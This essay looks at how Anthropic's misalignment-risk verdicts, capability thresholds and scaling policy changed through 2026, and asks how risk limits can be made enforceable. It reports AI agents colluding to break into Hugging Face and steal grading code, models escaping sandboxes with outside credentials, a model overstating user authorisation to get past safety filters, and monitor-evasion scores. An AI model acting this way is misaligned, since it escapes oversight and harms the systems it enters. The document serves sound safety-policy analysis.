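A regulator that divided a risk budget among developers would need each developer's risk as a number, but developers mostly describe their risk in words. Anthropic has done so often enough for outsiders to track how its wording changes between documents. Its verdicts concern the chance that a misaligned model, one whose conduct or aims depart from what the company intends, will contribute to a catastrophe.

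### Seven verdicts in 13 months

| Date | Main model | Anthropic's verdict on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
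| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

The series began as practice for reports that Anthropic expected its own policy to require later. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage, which they defined as a model acting on its own in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. They were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out a complex plan without getting caught. They described the risk as it stood and did not claim to have brought it below a level fixed in advance. The full report (Anthropic, 2025) relied largely on evidence from before 20 August, so most of the evidence behind the verdict was more than two months old when the report appeared.

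Anthropic's February verdict on Opus 4.6 depended partly on a comparison with the previous model, Opus 4.5. In its *Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that many people had used Opus 4.5 without seeing signs of dangerous goals, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have such goals either because its training and abilities were similar. Anthropic added that this is "not a fully general form of argument" and cannot show that all future models will be safe. It works only if the previous model has been in use for a while, has shown no warning signs and is not much less capable than the new one.

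With those conditions, the reasoning is better than the argument from small steps, because each release supplies new evidence about the next. But that evidence takes time to collect, so a company that releases models faster knows less about the last one when it judges the next. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that its case for Mythos 5.1 was somewhat weaker than its August case for Mythos 5, because its staff had not used the newer model for as long.

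In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gave less weight to experience with earlier models, because the gap in ability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between previous releases. The company rated the risk higher because the new model was much more capable and worked more independently. It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, testing and security. It thought these errors were tolerable for Mythos Preview, but that the same standard of care would not be good enough for more capable models.

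Anthropic revised that document within three days. On 7 April, Anthropic had written that it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, and that it had an achievable path to doing so. In the 10 April version, it kept the warning but claimed an achievable path only to "significant improvement", and only for the kinds of failure it had already found in Mythos Preview.

The June verdict comes closest to the argument from small steps. Anthropic found Mythos 5 slightly more capable than Mythos Preview and slightly less well behaved. It was also releasing a version of the model to the public, which added two possible routes to disaster, through other AI companies and through governments. It compared the model with Opus 4.8, already on general release, for those two routes and with Mythos Preview for everything else, and found no significant increase in risk in either case.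 But it also repeated that the risk was higher than before Mythos Preview, so the verdict still included April's increase. A developer that reported only the change since the last release would have left that increase out.

### How low is "low"?

Anthropic attaches no probability to these verdicts, though it is more specific about the harm it means, which includes raising the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. If "very low" covered everything below 1 in 1,000, the risk could grow ninefold, from 1 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000, and still be described as "very low".

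Anthropic also explains its verdicts in words rather than numbers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says in its review of the February report that Anthropic lists the factors that make each route to sabotage less likely and estimates the strength of each. In June, for instance, Anthropic called the model's apparent lack of motive to sabotage a government a "moderate" factor and its own ability to monitor government use a "weak" one. There is no agreed way to combine such ratings into a total.

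The labels are also not always distinct. In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic rated sabotage "very low but not negligible" in a table and then described all four risks in the table as "low". It published the system card for Mythos 5 on 9 June with the verdict "low" in the summary and "very low" in the detailed section, and corrected the summary on 25 June. When Anthropic changed the official verdict from "very low" to "low" in August, someone who had read only the uncorrected summary would have seen no change.

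The kind of harm being rated also changed. The October and February ratings covered the risk of contributing to "catastrophic" outcomes, the April and June ratings covered "significantly harmful" ones, and the September rating returned to catastrophic harm. The threats discussed were much the same throughout, and Anthropic did not cite the wording as a reason for any rating. But significantly harmful outcomes are a broader category than catastrophic ones, and therefore more likely, so if the wording made any difference, the rise between June and September was slightly larger than it looks.

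### The break-in at Hugging Face

The August change followed an incident at another company. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on many AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another and from the outside world. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The attackers seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. OpenAI says that on 19 July five agents built on the work of others to run commands on its research computers, change its evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

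The attack was clearly unacceptable, even without a comparison to an earlier model's error rate. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the case depends on what OpenAI should have foreseen, smaller incidents that seemed unimportant at the time could become evidence.

The break-in also led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents in which its models had got into real systems. In a follow-up letter, US Representative Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered earlier questions. The office asked whether the company could now say that there had been only three incidents, whether anyone had warned it beforehand, and how close one model had come to getting money it was after.

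These incidents were abrupt too, but Anthropic, which had logs of the runs, found the problem only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, uses them against one of the company's main arguments, that its monitoring would probably catch a model behaving dangerously. A large step is easier to notice than a small one, but only if someone is looking or, as at Hugging Face, a victim complains.

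### From "very low" to "low"

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* is an outsider's attempt to explain the reasoning in Anthropic's 186-page August risk report, which the company had set out more formally than before. Anthropic divided the risk into parts and made a separate claim about each. These included claims that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knows about does little expected harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general.

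Together, the claims pointed to a very low risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic as saying its arguments "likely still support" that rating. But the company raised the rating to "low" because the recent incidents had made it less certain. The Next Web describes this as a response to uncertainty rather than to new evidence. That seems too generous, because the incidents were evidence about how well Anthropic's tests contained its models and how quickly it noticed when they did not, and several of its claims depend on both.

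Mowshowitz agreed with the higher rating and would have wanted it even if he had accepted most of the claims. He objected mainly to the assumption that harm would come by one of eight routes Anthropic had listed. He thought the trouble at OpenAI had been mostly incidental damage by agents pursuing other goals, whereas Anthropic's list consisted largely of deliberate plots.

Anthropic rated Mythos 5 "very low" in June and "low" in August, so the rating went up without a new release. A company that only checked whether its latest model was worse than the previous one could not have made this correction. According to the argument from small steps, a developer will keep repeating its first verdict, but Anthropic changed its verdict on Mythos 5.

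In September, Anthropic went back to comparing models. It found that nothing about Mythos 5.1 implied a significant increase in risk, so the risk "remains low". One comparison used a test called LinuxArena, in which a model tries to carry out a hidden task while another model monitors it. When Mythos 5.1 answered without first reasoning at length, it succeeded undetected 22% of the time. Mythos Preview's best rate was 15%, against the weaker monitor Anthropic used in April. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at evading current oversight than Mythos Preview had been when it was released.

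Counting improvements in the monitor is reasonable, since what matters is whether the model gets caught. But 22% is nearly 50% higher than 15%, and Anthropic gave no figure for what would count as a significant increase. When the model did reason first, its rate was 13.9%, slightly below the old rate, so the conclusion also depends on which setting matters more.

The choice of baseline also mattered. To judge whether Mythos 5.1's known faults raised the risk, Anthropic compared it with Mythos 5, which the company and AISI had found to be the most aggressive model they had tested. The new model was an improvement on Mythos 5 but a slight step back from Opus 5, which had come out in July. Anthropic can reasonably reply that a company-wide rating has to allow for the worst model in use, so a newer model that behaves better than the worst one does not raise it. But this also means that several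 releases in a row could each be worse than the last without affecting the rating, as long as none was worse than Mythos 5.

The "low" rating had no automatic consequence. Anthropic had not said in advance that it would stop, slow down or add a particular safeguard if the rating rose, and it released Mythos 5.1 within weeks. In its February report, Anthropic had judged that the benefits of its work to society outweighed the harms, given the risks at the time. The higher rating means more expected harm to weigh against those benefits, but without numbers it is hard to say how much more.

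### Did misbehaviour rise with the ratings?

Like AISI's cheating rates, Anthropic's figures do not rise steadily. One of its tests puts a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The difference between the last two is too small to mean much, but both rates are about a twelfth of Mythos 5's. The risk rating stayed at "low" despite this fall.

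This could mean that the rating is too insensitive, but there are reasons for caution about the scores. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. In 96% of cases in one of AISI's tests, an early version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic said that such suspicion makes it harder to predict how the model will behave in real use.

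Monitoring of real use gives some independent evidence. When Anthropic's staff tried Mythos 5.1 before its release, the model occasionally worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and always to finish the user's task. That rate is low, but it could still mean nearly 100 cases per million responses, and it includes only the cases that the monitoring caught.

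The series in Anthropic's documents that most resembles the 20 invented models measures ability. The company combines many test results into an index, on which a Claude model from June 2024 scores 130. Mythos 5 scored 159.5 in June 2026, Opus 5 scored 160.7 in July and Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 in September. The last two steps are each a little over one point, while each score's margin of uncertainty is about ten points wide. Nobody could be sure from the index that Opus 5 was more capable than Mythos 5, or Mythos 5.1 more capable than Opus 5, but the rise of 32 points in just over two years is unmistakable.

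Even this series had one large step, at Mythos Preview. Anthropic regards it as a single jump that raised the whole trend but did not speed up later progress. The company has since used that jump for comparison, saying in August that its unreleased Model 2 did not show one as big as the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz thinks that jump was worth several ordinary releases, so a model could fall well short of it and still be a considerable advance.

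A series of releases can also leave out the most capable models, such as Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic's staff were using the model heavily, although the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to sell. Since several of the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic identifies involve its own research, a model can pose a catastrophic risk even if the company never releases it.

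### A threshold that nobody could rule out

Anthropic's verdicts are judgements about overall risk. Its capability thresholds were supposed to be firmer, because the company would decide in advance what a certain level of ability would require.

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (September 2023) borrowed the idea of numbered safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. A model would need AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with sources such as search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to act autonomously. Anthropic committed to pausing if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In October 2024, it replaced the ASL-3 criteria with separate capability thresholds. One concerned help with weapons for people with basic technical training.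 Another was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

Anthropic had been able to rule out that each of its earlier models had crossed the weapons threshold. In May 2025, it could neither rule this out nor confirm it for Claude Opus 4, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. In one trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored an average of 25% with only the internet and 63% with the internet and Opus 4.

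This is a sensible way to treat a borderline case. Because Anthropic put the burden of proof on itself, it had to act as soon as there was doubt about whether the threshold had been crossed, instead of waiting until it was clear.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 before it could prove the level was necessary, but about a week earlier it had slightly weakened the level's security standard. The revised standard no longer required the company to protect its models against theft by certain insiders with access to the relevant systems. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised Anthropic for weakening the requirement just before it took effect.

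### Sixteen members of staff

The threshold for automating research proved harder to judge. Anthropic tested models on programming and research tasks, and a model that failed them could not plausibly replace a researcher. By Opus 4.6, in February 2026, models were passing most of the tasks. Passing did not prove that a model could do the whole job, so the tests could no longer show whether a model had crossed the threshold.

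Anthropic then based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out. None of the 16 thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

The employees knew the work and had used the model, which makes their judgement valuable. But 16 is a small sample. Even if one employee in 20 disagreed, there would be a 44% chance that 16 chosen at random would all give the same answer. They also worked for the company that wanted to release the model. And each had to decide what counts as replacing a colleague, which has many borderline cases of its own.

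When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage report for every more capable model, to the standard its policy required above the threshold. This would spare it from relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of whether a model had crossed the threshold. Its February report on Opus 4.6 fulfilled that promise. As with Opus 4, Anthropic responded to doubt about whether the model had crossed the threshold by meeting some of the requirements for models above it.

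### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published the third version of its policy, partly because of what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models had clearly come close to some of its thresholds, but the science of testing was not good enough to show whether they had crossed them. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could not argue convincingly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies might have helped, but more capable models existed by the time they were finished.

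Anthropic had hoped crossing a threshold would give it a clear warning to show to governments and competitors. An ambiguous crossing was much less persuasive, and governments had in any case done little. The company also thought a single developer might be unable to meet the old policy's strictest security requirements. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and put more weight on regular risk reports.

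Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *Time* magazine that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. This is a strong objection to relying on periodic judgements. But the old thresholds had not set off a clear alarm either. In May 2025 and again in February 2026, they led to a long argument about whether a model had crossed them. His objection is most convincing if better tests would have made those thresholds usable.

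Anthropic's staff first used an early version of Mythos Preview on the day the new policy came out. A company that releases models so often will find it hard to choose its rules at a time when no pending decision could influence them. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic changed the rules to suit the model, and a rewrite of that size must have taken months.

### What happened to the thresholds afterwards

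The new policy changed the question about research from whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's job to whether AI had sped up progress enough to fit two years' worth into one. The evidence Anthropic relied on has also changed several times.

| Model | What would cross the line | Main grounds for saying the model had not |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Doing all the work of an entry-level researcher | Survey of 16 staff |
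| Mythos Preview | Fitting two years of progress into one | Recent gains had other causes |
| Mythos 5 | Much the same | Daily use by staff; pace of progress |
| Mythos 5.1 | Much the same | The same, plus a new test based on past engineering problems |

When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5, it wrote that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers and engineers, "especially relatively senior ones". The 2024 threshold would have required a comparison with the most junior ones. Anthropic had openly changed the threshold, and senior staff are a fair comparison if the question is whether AI could double the pace of research. But that comparison doesn't show whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, which people who remember it might reasonably want to know.

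The new test, CoBench, is more concrete. A model receives a past snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Outsiders can compare models' scores with the 85% mark, at least until models pass this test too.

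The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons has also moved. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet usefully help well-resourced groups produce them. By June, it thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help such groups, but still placed it below the threshold, in "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". By September, it described the threshold as the ability to substitute for rare expert talent, which it regards as the main obstacle to developing these weapons. Mowshowitz accepts that this is the most important way a model could help, but worries about a definition that covers nothing else, since a model could make existing experts five times as productive without replacing any of them.

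Anthropic's conclusion stayed the same while its confidence fell. In April, it concluded that Mythos Preview was below the research threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. In June, it found the judgement about novel weapons much less clear than before. In August, Axios notes, it was less confident about automated research than in previous risk reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Each admission is honest, and none would justify a halt by itself. But a company can keep reporting that its models are below the threshold, with slightly less confidence each time, until it has hardly any confidence left. To prevent that, it would have to say how confident it needs to be.

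### Reading the rules seriously but not literally

Anthropic changed the policy often enough that, by Opus 4.8, the system card had a section called "Changes to our RSP" listing the changes since the previous assessments. Mowshowitz has concluded from this record that he should take such policies seriously but not literally. He expects a leading company to change a threshold or find a way around it if its model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects the company to act as though a model had crossed the threshold if it stays below but is obviously dangerous in the way the rule was meant to measure.

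Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking skills, and stated that its policy had not required this. So the strictest release decision in the series came from judgement about a large and obvious step, with no threshold involved.

Mowshowitz thinks companies should sometimes be able to relax their rules, because otherwise they would be reluctant to make strict ones. But he wants them to need much better reasons than they do now, especially when a model is waiting for release, and sometimes to honour a threshold even when they think the case should not count. A company that makes an exception whenever one seems sensible has the same problem as the self-torturer who planned to stop at 25 and then preferred 26.

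### OpenAI and Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. "Critical" is the higher of two levels in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI required safeguards for models at that level during development as well as before release.

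OpenAI's decision resembles Anthropic's in May 2025, since neither company could show that its model was below a threshold, and each acted for that reason. Anthropic had stronger safeguards ready and could release Opus 4 with them, while OpenAI held its model back, a month after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The slowdown was costly because customers could buy a rival's model in the meantime. An analyst quoted by Axios thought Anthropic would probably be the first to build human-level AI if other companies slowed down and Anthropic did not pause its internal work.

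OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds differ, which makes it hard to compare the companies' caution. In April, Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, which sounds close to OpenAI's critical level. Yet in September Anthropic put Mythos 5.1, its strongest model for cybersecurity, in the lower of its two tiers, because the upper tier also requires inventing new methods of attack, which Anthropic had not seen the model do. It added safeguards anyway because the model was getting closer to the upper tier.

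OpenAI did not hold Astra back permanently, and by November a model called GPT-6.2 Astra was among the strongest available to the public. Several things could explain the release. Further tests might have shown that the model was below the critical level, or new safeguards might have made it acceptable whatever its level. OpenAI might also have removed or restricted some abilities, changed the threshold, or accepted more doubt than it had in August. In the first three cases the threshold would have worked as intended, while in the last two it would only have delayed the release. Customers can't tell from the release alone which of these happened. They would need OpenAI to publish what it could not rule out in August and what had changed by the time it released the model.

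## Can absolute thresholds escape the problem?

An absolute threshold can stop a series of small steps, but a developer may not be able to tell whether a model has crossed it. Limiting every model to unauthorised actions in 10% of tasks would stop the invented series at model 10. Anthropic's capability thresholds were also absolute, yet the company found its models in a "zone of ambiguity". OpenAI held back Astra without knowing whether the model had crossed the company's own threshold.

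### What makes a threshold absolute

People who call a limit absolute may mean any of five things. The 10% limit has a fixed reference point, because it stays the same whatever earlier models did. It also has a sharp boundary, since 10% passes and 10.1% fails, and it is measurable, since testers can count unauthorised actions. A legislature could also attach a response in advance, such as compulsory withdrawal of any model above 10%, and make the limit hard to revise by putting it in a statute.

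A threshold can have some of these properties without the others. The cap on Iran's uranium stockpile was fixed, sharp and measurable to a tenth of a kilogram, but governments had no agreed response to a small breach. An independent board with the power to halt any "clearly dangerous" model would provide a firm response but no sharp boundary.

| Property | Version of the argument it helps with | How small steps can return |
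|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference point | Practical | The same number comes to stand for more danger |
| Sharp boundary | Conceptual | Test results are too uncertain to show who has crossed it |
| Measurable quantity | Strategic | Developers stop just below the line or improve only the score |
| Response attached in advance | Practical and strategic | Officials waive the response to small breaches |
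| Difficulty of revision | Practical and strategic | People reinterpret the terms instead |

A sharp boundary settles the conceptual version of the problem because nobody has to search for the last acceptable model. It does little to restrain a developer who wants one more release, just as knowing his exact setting did not stop the self-torturer. That developer needs a fixed reference point to see how far the series of releases has gone, and a penalty or outside veto that makes going further unattractive. A regulator facing salami tactics needs evidence that someone has crossed the line, and the developer has to expect a response to crossing it.

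### How small steps get back in

Suppose the limit is 10% and a model scores 10.4% in a test with a margin of error of three percentage points. The developer can truthfully say that the real rate may be 9.9%. If the next model scores 10.9%, the developer can say much the same. The limit is still sharp, but the evidence that a model has crossed it builds up gradually, so the small-steps argument now applies to the test results instead of the models.

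Better tests would help, but they are hard to build. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, has warned that commitments triggered by capability thresholds rely on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations are not on track to fill that role. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

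A second problem is clustering just below the line. Economists have found an unusual number of French companies with 49 employees, because many labour regulations start at 50. Bank customers likewise split cash deposits to stay under reporting thresholds. Clustering is harmless if the line is in the right place and everyone measures honestly. But a developer whose model is measured at 9.9% against a 10% limit has no room for measurement error, and it can exploit that error by testing the model several times and publishing the best result. A model over the limit will then often appear to be under it.

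Redefinition is subtler, because the number stays the same while people change what they count. A developer could decide that deleting a temporary file without permission does not count as an unauthorised action. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, address this problem for a limit on the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to avoid it. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They propose a narrower one so that companies can use spare computing power for safety, but they would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI progress.

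Finally, officials may not carry out the response. Taking a developer to court costs as much for a model at 10.4% as for one at 15%, and achieves less. If a regulator always overlooks breaches of up to half a point, developers will treat 10.5% as the limit, and a developer whose model is at 10.9% will point out that it is only 0.4 points over that. A penalty that rises smoothly with the size of the breach, such as an automatic charge for each tenth of a point, would cost little to apply at 10.4%, and the regulator could keep compulsory withdrawal for larger breaches.

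### How wide should a buffer be?

A developer can allow for measurement error by acting before its test results reach the threshold. The gap it leaves is called a buffer. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100 on some scale of ability, the test's error has a standard deviation of 8 points, and each generation of models gains 5 points.

If the developer waits for a result of 100, a model whose true score is 100 has an even chance of scoring lower and being missed. To cut that chance to 5%, the developer has to act 1.645 standard deviations, or 13.2 points, early, at a result of 86.8. If scores rise 5 points a generation, it will act about 2.6 generations before the model reaches the real threshold.

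| Score at which the developer acts | Chance that a model at 100 slips through | Generations early |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0 |
| 92 | 16% | 1.6 |
| 86.8 | 5% | 2.6 |
| 81.4 | 1% | 3.7 |

At one major release every 29 days, 2.6 generations is about 11 weeks. The developer gives up or delays models that would have been safe, but a more accurate test reduces this loss. If the typical error were 4 points instead of 8, the developer could wait until 93.4 with the same 5% risk and would lose only 1.3 generations.

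The calculation allows for error in a single test but not for growth while the developer decides what to do. If the next generation will be in use before anyone acts on the result, the developer should subtract another 5 points and act at 81.8.

Testing every generation can make an unnoticed crossing much less likely. Suppose four successive models have true scores of 85, 90, 95 and 100. If the test errors are independent, the chance that all four score below 86.8 is about 0.2%. More tests also mean more false alarms, since a model at 80 has about a 20% chance of scoring above 86.8. But errors in AI tests often have a common cause. If a test leaves out an important skill, every model in the series will score too low, and repeating the test won't help.

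The same method works for a limit on misbehaviour. With 475 runs, about the number AISI used for each OpenAI model, a developer with a 10% limit should act once the measured rate reaches about 7.7%. But AISI's monitor can miss cases. If it misses a fifth of them, a model that misbehaves in 10% of runs will have an average measured rate of 8%, and its chance of scoring below 7.7% rises from 5% to about 42%. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them would cause the same kind of error, and nobody knows how large that error would be.

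People can also argue for shrinking the buffer a little at a time. A developer whose model scores 87 can say that the danger starts at 100 and that 87 is obviously safe, which is probably true. If the developer gives up half the buffer for that reason and acts only at 93.4, the chance of missing a model at 100 rises from 5% to about 20%. One defence is to attach a mild response, such as more thorough testing, to the lower line and the severe response to a higher one, because people are less likely to fight over a line when crossing it has only mild consequences.

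### If nobody knows where the danger begins

The buffer calculation assumes that someone knows the danger starts at 100. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg used an experiment on climate negotiations, published in 2012, to study what happens when people don't know where the danger starts.

Participants played in groups of ten. Each person had ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1, and could keep or contribute them. Every contributed chip earned each of the ten players €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15, which represented a climate catastrophe. Before contributing, the players could suggest a target and make non-binding pledges.

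To reach 150 with equal shares, each player had to contribute all ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, which cost €6. A player who expected the others to do this had good reason to do the same, because holding back one expensive chip would save €1 but lose €15.05. Most groups that knew the danger point reached it. Groups that knew the danger point but not how much they would lose by falling short did about as well.

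In another version, the players knew only that the danger point was somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely. Cooperation collapsed, and groups typically contributed fewer than 100 chips, which made the loss certain.

The payoffs explain why. When the danger point is uncertain, the risk of catastrophe falls gradually as chips are added instead of all at once, so no single chip seems to matter much. Within the uncertain range, one more chip reduces the risk by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Adding the €0.05 return brings this to €0.20, far less than the €1 cost of an expensive chip. But the ten players together gain €2, so the group would do best if everyone contributed everything.

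In 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg reported a second experiment, which varied the width of the range. When the range was narrow, groups often avoided the catastrophe, but when it was wide they almost always failed. With the payoffs above, a range of 145 to 155 makes each chip inside it worth €1.55 to the person who contributes it, so paying €1 makes sense. A range of 140 to 160 reduces this to €0.80. Contributing stops being worth €1 when the range is wider than about 16 chips. A modest improvement in knowledge could therefore change everyone's behaviour if it narrowed the range past that point, but otherwise might change very little.

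AI developers are more like the groups with the wide range, because experts disagree about which abilities would be catastrophic and how close models are to them. If this comparison holds, warning competing developers that danger lies somewhere ahead will probably not make them hold back, even if they all believe it. A government could try to create a known danger point by attaching a heavy, certain penalty to a definite limit. But a developer can hope that the government will relent, whereas the players in the experiment could count on the €15 loss.

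The players were also equals who each made one decision for small stakes, while AI developers differ in size, watch one another and decide repeatedly, which gives them more chance to build trust or retaliate. One player's extra chips could make up for another's selfishness, but if a single company can cause a catastrophe by itself, the others' restraint will not make up for it.

### None versus some

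Thomas Schelling thought people who cannot negotiate freely are more likely to settle on a difference in kind than on a difference in degree. His main example in *Arms and Influence* was poison gas. Both sides in the Second World War had large stocks of it but did not use it against each other on the battlefields of Europe. They could have imagined many partial limits, such as gas only for defence or only against soldiers. Schelling argued that any rule allowing "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances, whereas "no gas" is simple enough for enemies to reach without discussion.

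He made a similar point about self-control. Someone trying to give up smoking may find it easier to smoke no cigarettes than to keep to a daily ration, because there is always a case for one more. The heap paradox hardly applies to a limit of none, since one cigarette is plainly more than none. The limit is also easy to remember, and a breach is hard to explain away as a matter of interpretation.

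This idea applies better to AI developers' own decisions than to their models' behaviour. A developer can decide that no model will ever control the launch of a nuclear weapon. It cannot decide that its models will never take an unauthorised action, because it does not choose their mistakes. It also could not show that it had succeeded, because a model that behaves perfectly in 475 test runs might still misbehave in about 0.6% of tasks, which would be more than 6,000 times in a million.

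Even a total ban can be weakened gradually if it is unclear what the ban covers. If a model at first only advises on a nuclear launch, later ranks the options, and eventually prepares the order for an officer who has ten seconds to object, it is hard to say when it began to control the launch. Schelling's rule would work best if governments kept AI out of the whole launch system, but they would lose any benefits of using it there, such as faster warning of an attack.

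Many proposed limits on AI follow this pattern. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. A red line is a limit declared in advance, and crossing it is supposed to bring a definite response. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable red lines with robust enforcement. The organisers' suggestions included bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons, on using it for mass surveillance and on systems that can copy themselves without human approval.

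After choosing a line, a government still has to define what crosses it. In December 2024, researchers in China reported that existing models had copied themselves in a test, and much of the discussion was about whether the test counted. The models had been given the tools and told to copy themselves, on undefended machines. A government that wanted to ban self-copying would have to say whether copying under those conditions was a breach.

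### Do ignored red lines weaken later ones?

By 2026, some people who had supported red lines thought AI companies had already crossed most of the plausible ones. For example, earlier proposals would have denied AI agents unrestricted internet access, which companies now sell as a product. Critics say developers adjust their limits the way reservoir managers might lower a "do not drink below this line" sign each time the water reaches it.

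Those critics argue that every red line people draw and then ignore makes the next one less useful. They fear that if an AI system helped someone kill dozens of people with a chemical weapon, the public might see it as one more crossed line instead of an obvious reason to act. They do not object to limits that someone will enforce, but they think campaigners should get political backing for enforcement before drawing more lines, or stop drawing them.

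Their opponents reply that murders don't make the law against murder pointless. They see the failures so far as a reason to define red lines better and enforce them, and say that a company that ignores or redraws one at least reveals something about itself. They add that a red line should forbid a decision, such as releasing a model that fails a certain safety test, because if it is defined as a disaster, people will find out too late that it has been crossed.

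Both sides want enforcement, so the remaining question is how much people learn from a failure to enforce. Suppose the public thinks a company is equally likely to be firm, acting on 80% of crossings, or lax, acting on 20%. The chance that the company is firm falls from 50% to 20% after one ignored crossing, and to about 6% after two. The critics are therefore right that credibility can disappear quickly.

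But when a line is crossed and nothing happens, people learn mostly about whoever was supposed to respond. Two broken company promises are good evidence about the company but weak evidence about whether a court would enforce a statute. A line can also serve as a fixed reference point even if crossing it brings no response. Anthropic wrote down in 2024 that it was watching for a model able to replace an entry-level researcher, which made it easier for outsiders to notice when the company began to ask a different question.

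It therefore makes sense for a company or government to make few promises that it must itself keep, and to publish benchmarks that carry no commitment more freely. Calling both "red lines" invites the disappointment that the critics describe.

### Limits on risk, ability and computing power

A regulator that wants an enforceable limit still has to decide what to measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three options. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, a capability threshold limits what a model can do, and a compute threshold limits the number of calculations used to train it. The paper finds that risk, which people care about most, is the hardest of the three to measure.

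Other industries set risk thresholds. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators use two thresholds, considering a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, they can ask for improvements without having to treat every plant as safe or unsafe.

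Koessler and her colleagues thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. They also worried that a firm risk limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. They recommended that companies first choose a tolerable level of risk, then work out which abilities would push the risk above that level, and use those abilities as the thresholds for everyday decisions.

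Suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The yearly risk of at least one success is then about 1%. If a government will tolerate an increase of one percentage point, a model may at most double each group's chance, so the capability threshold is the point at which a model doubles novices' success rate in a realistic trial. But if there are really 100 such groups, the same doubling raises the yearly risk from 9.5% to 18.1%. The developer's capability threshold, though precise, would then allow almost nine times the increase in risk that the government meant to accept.

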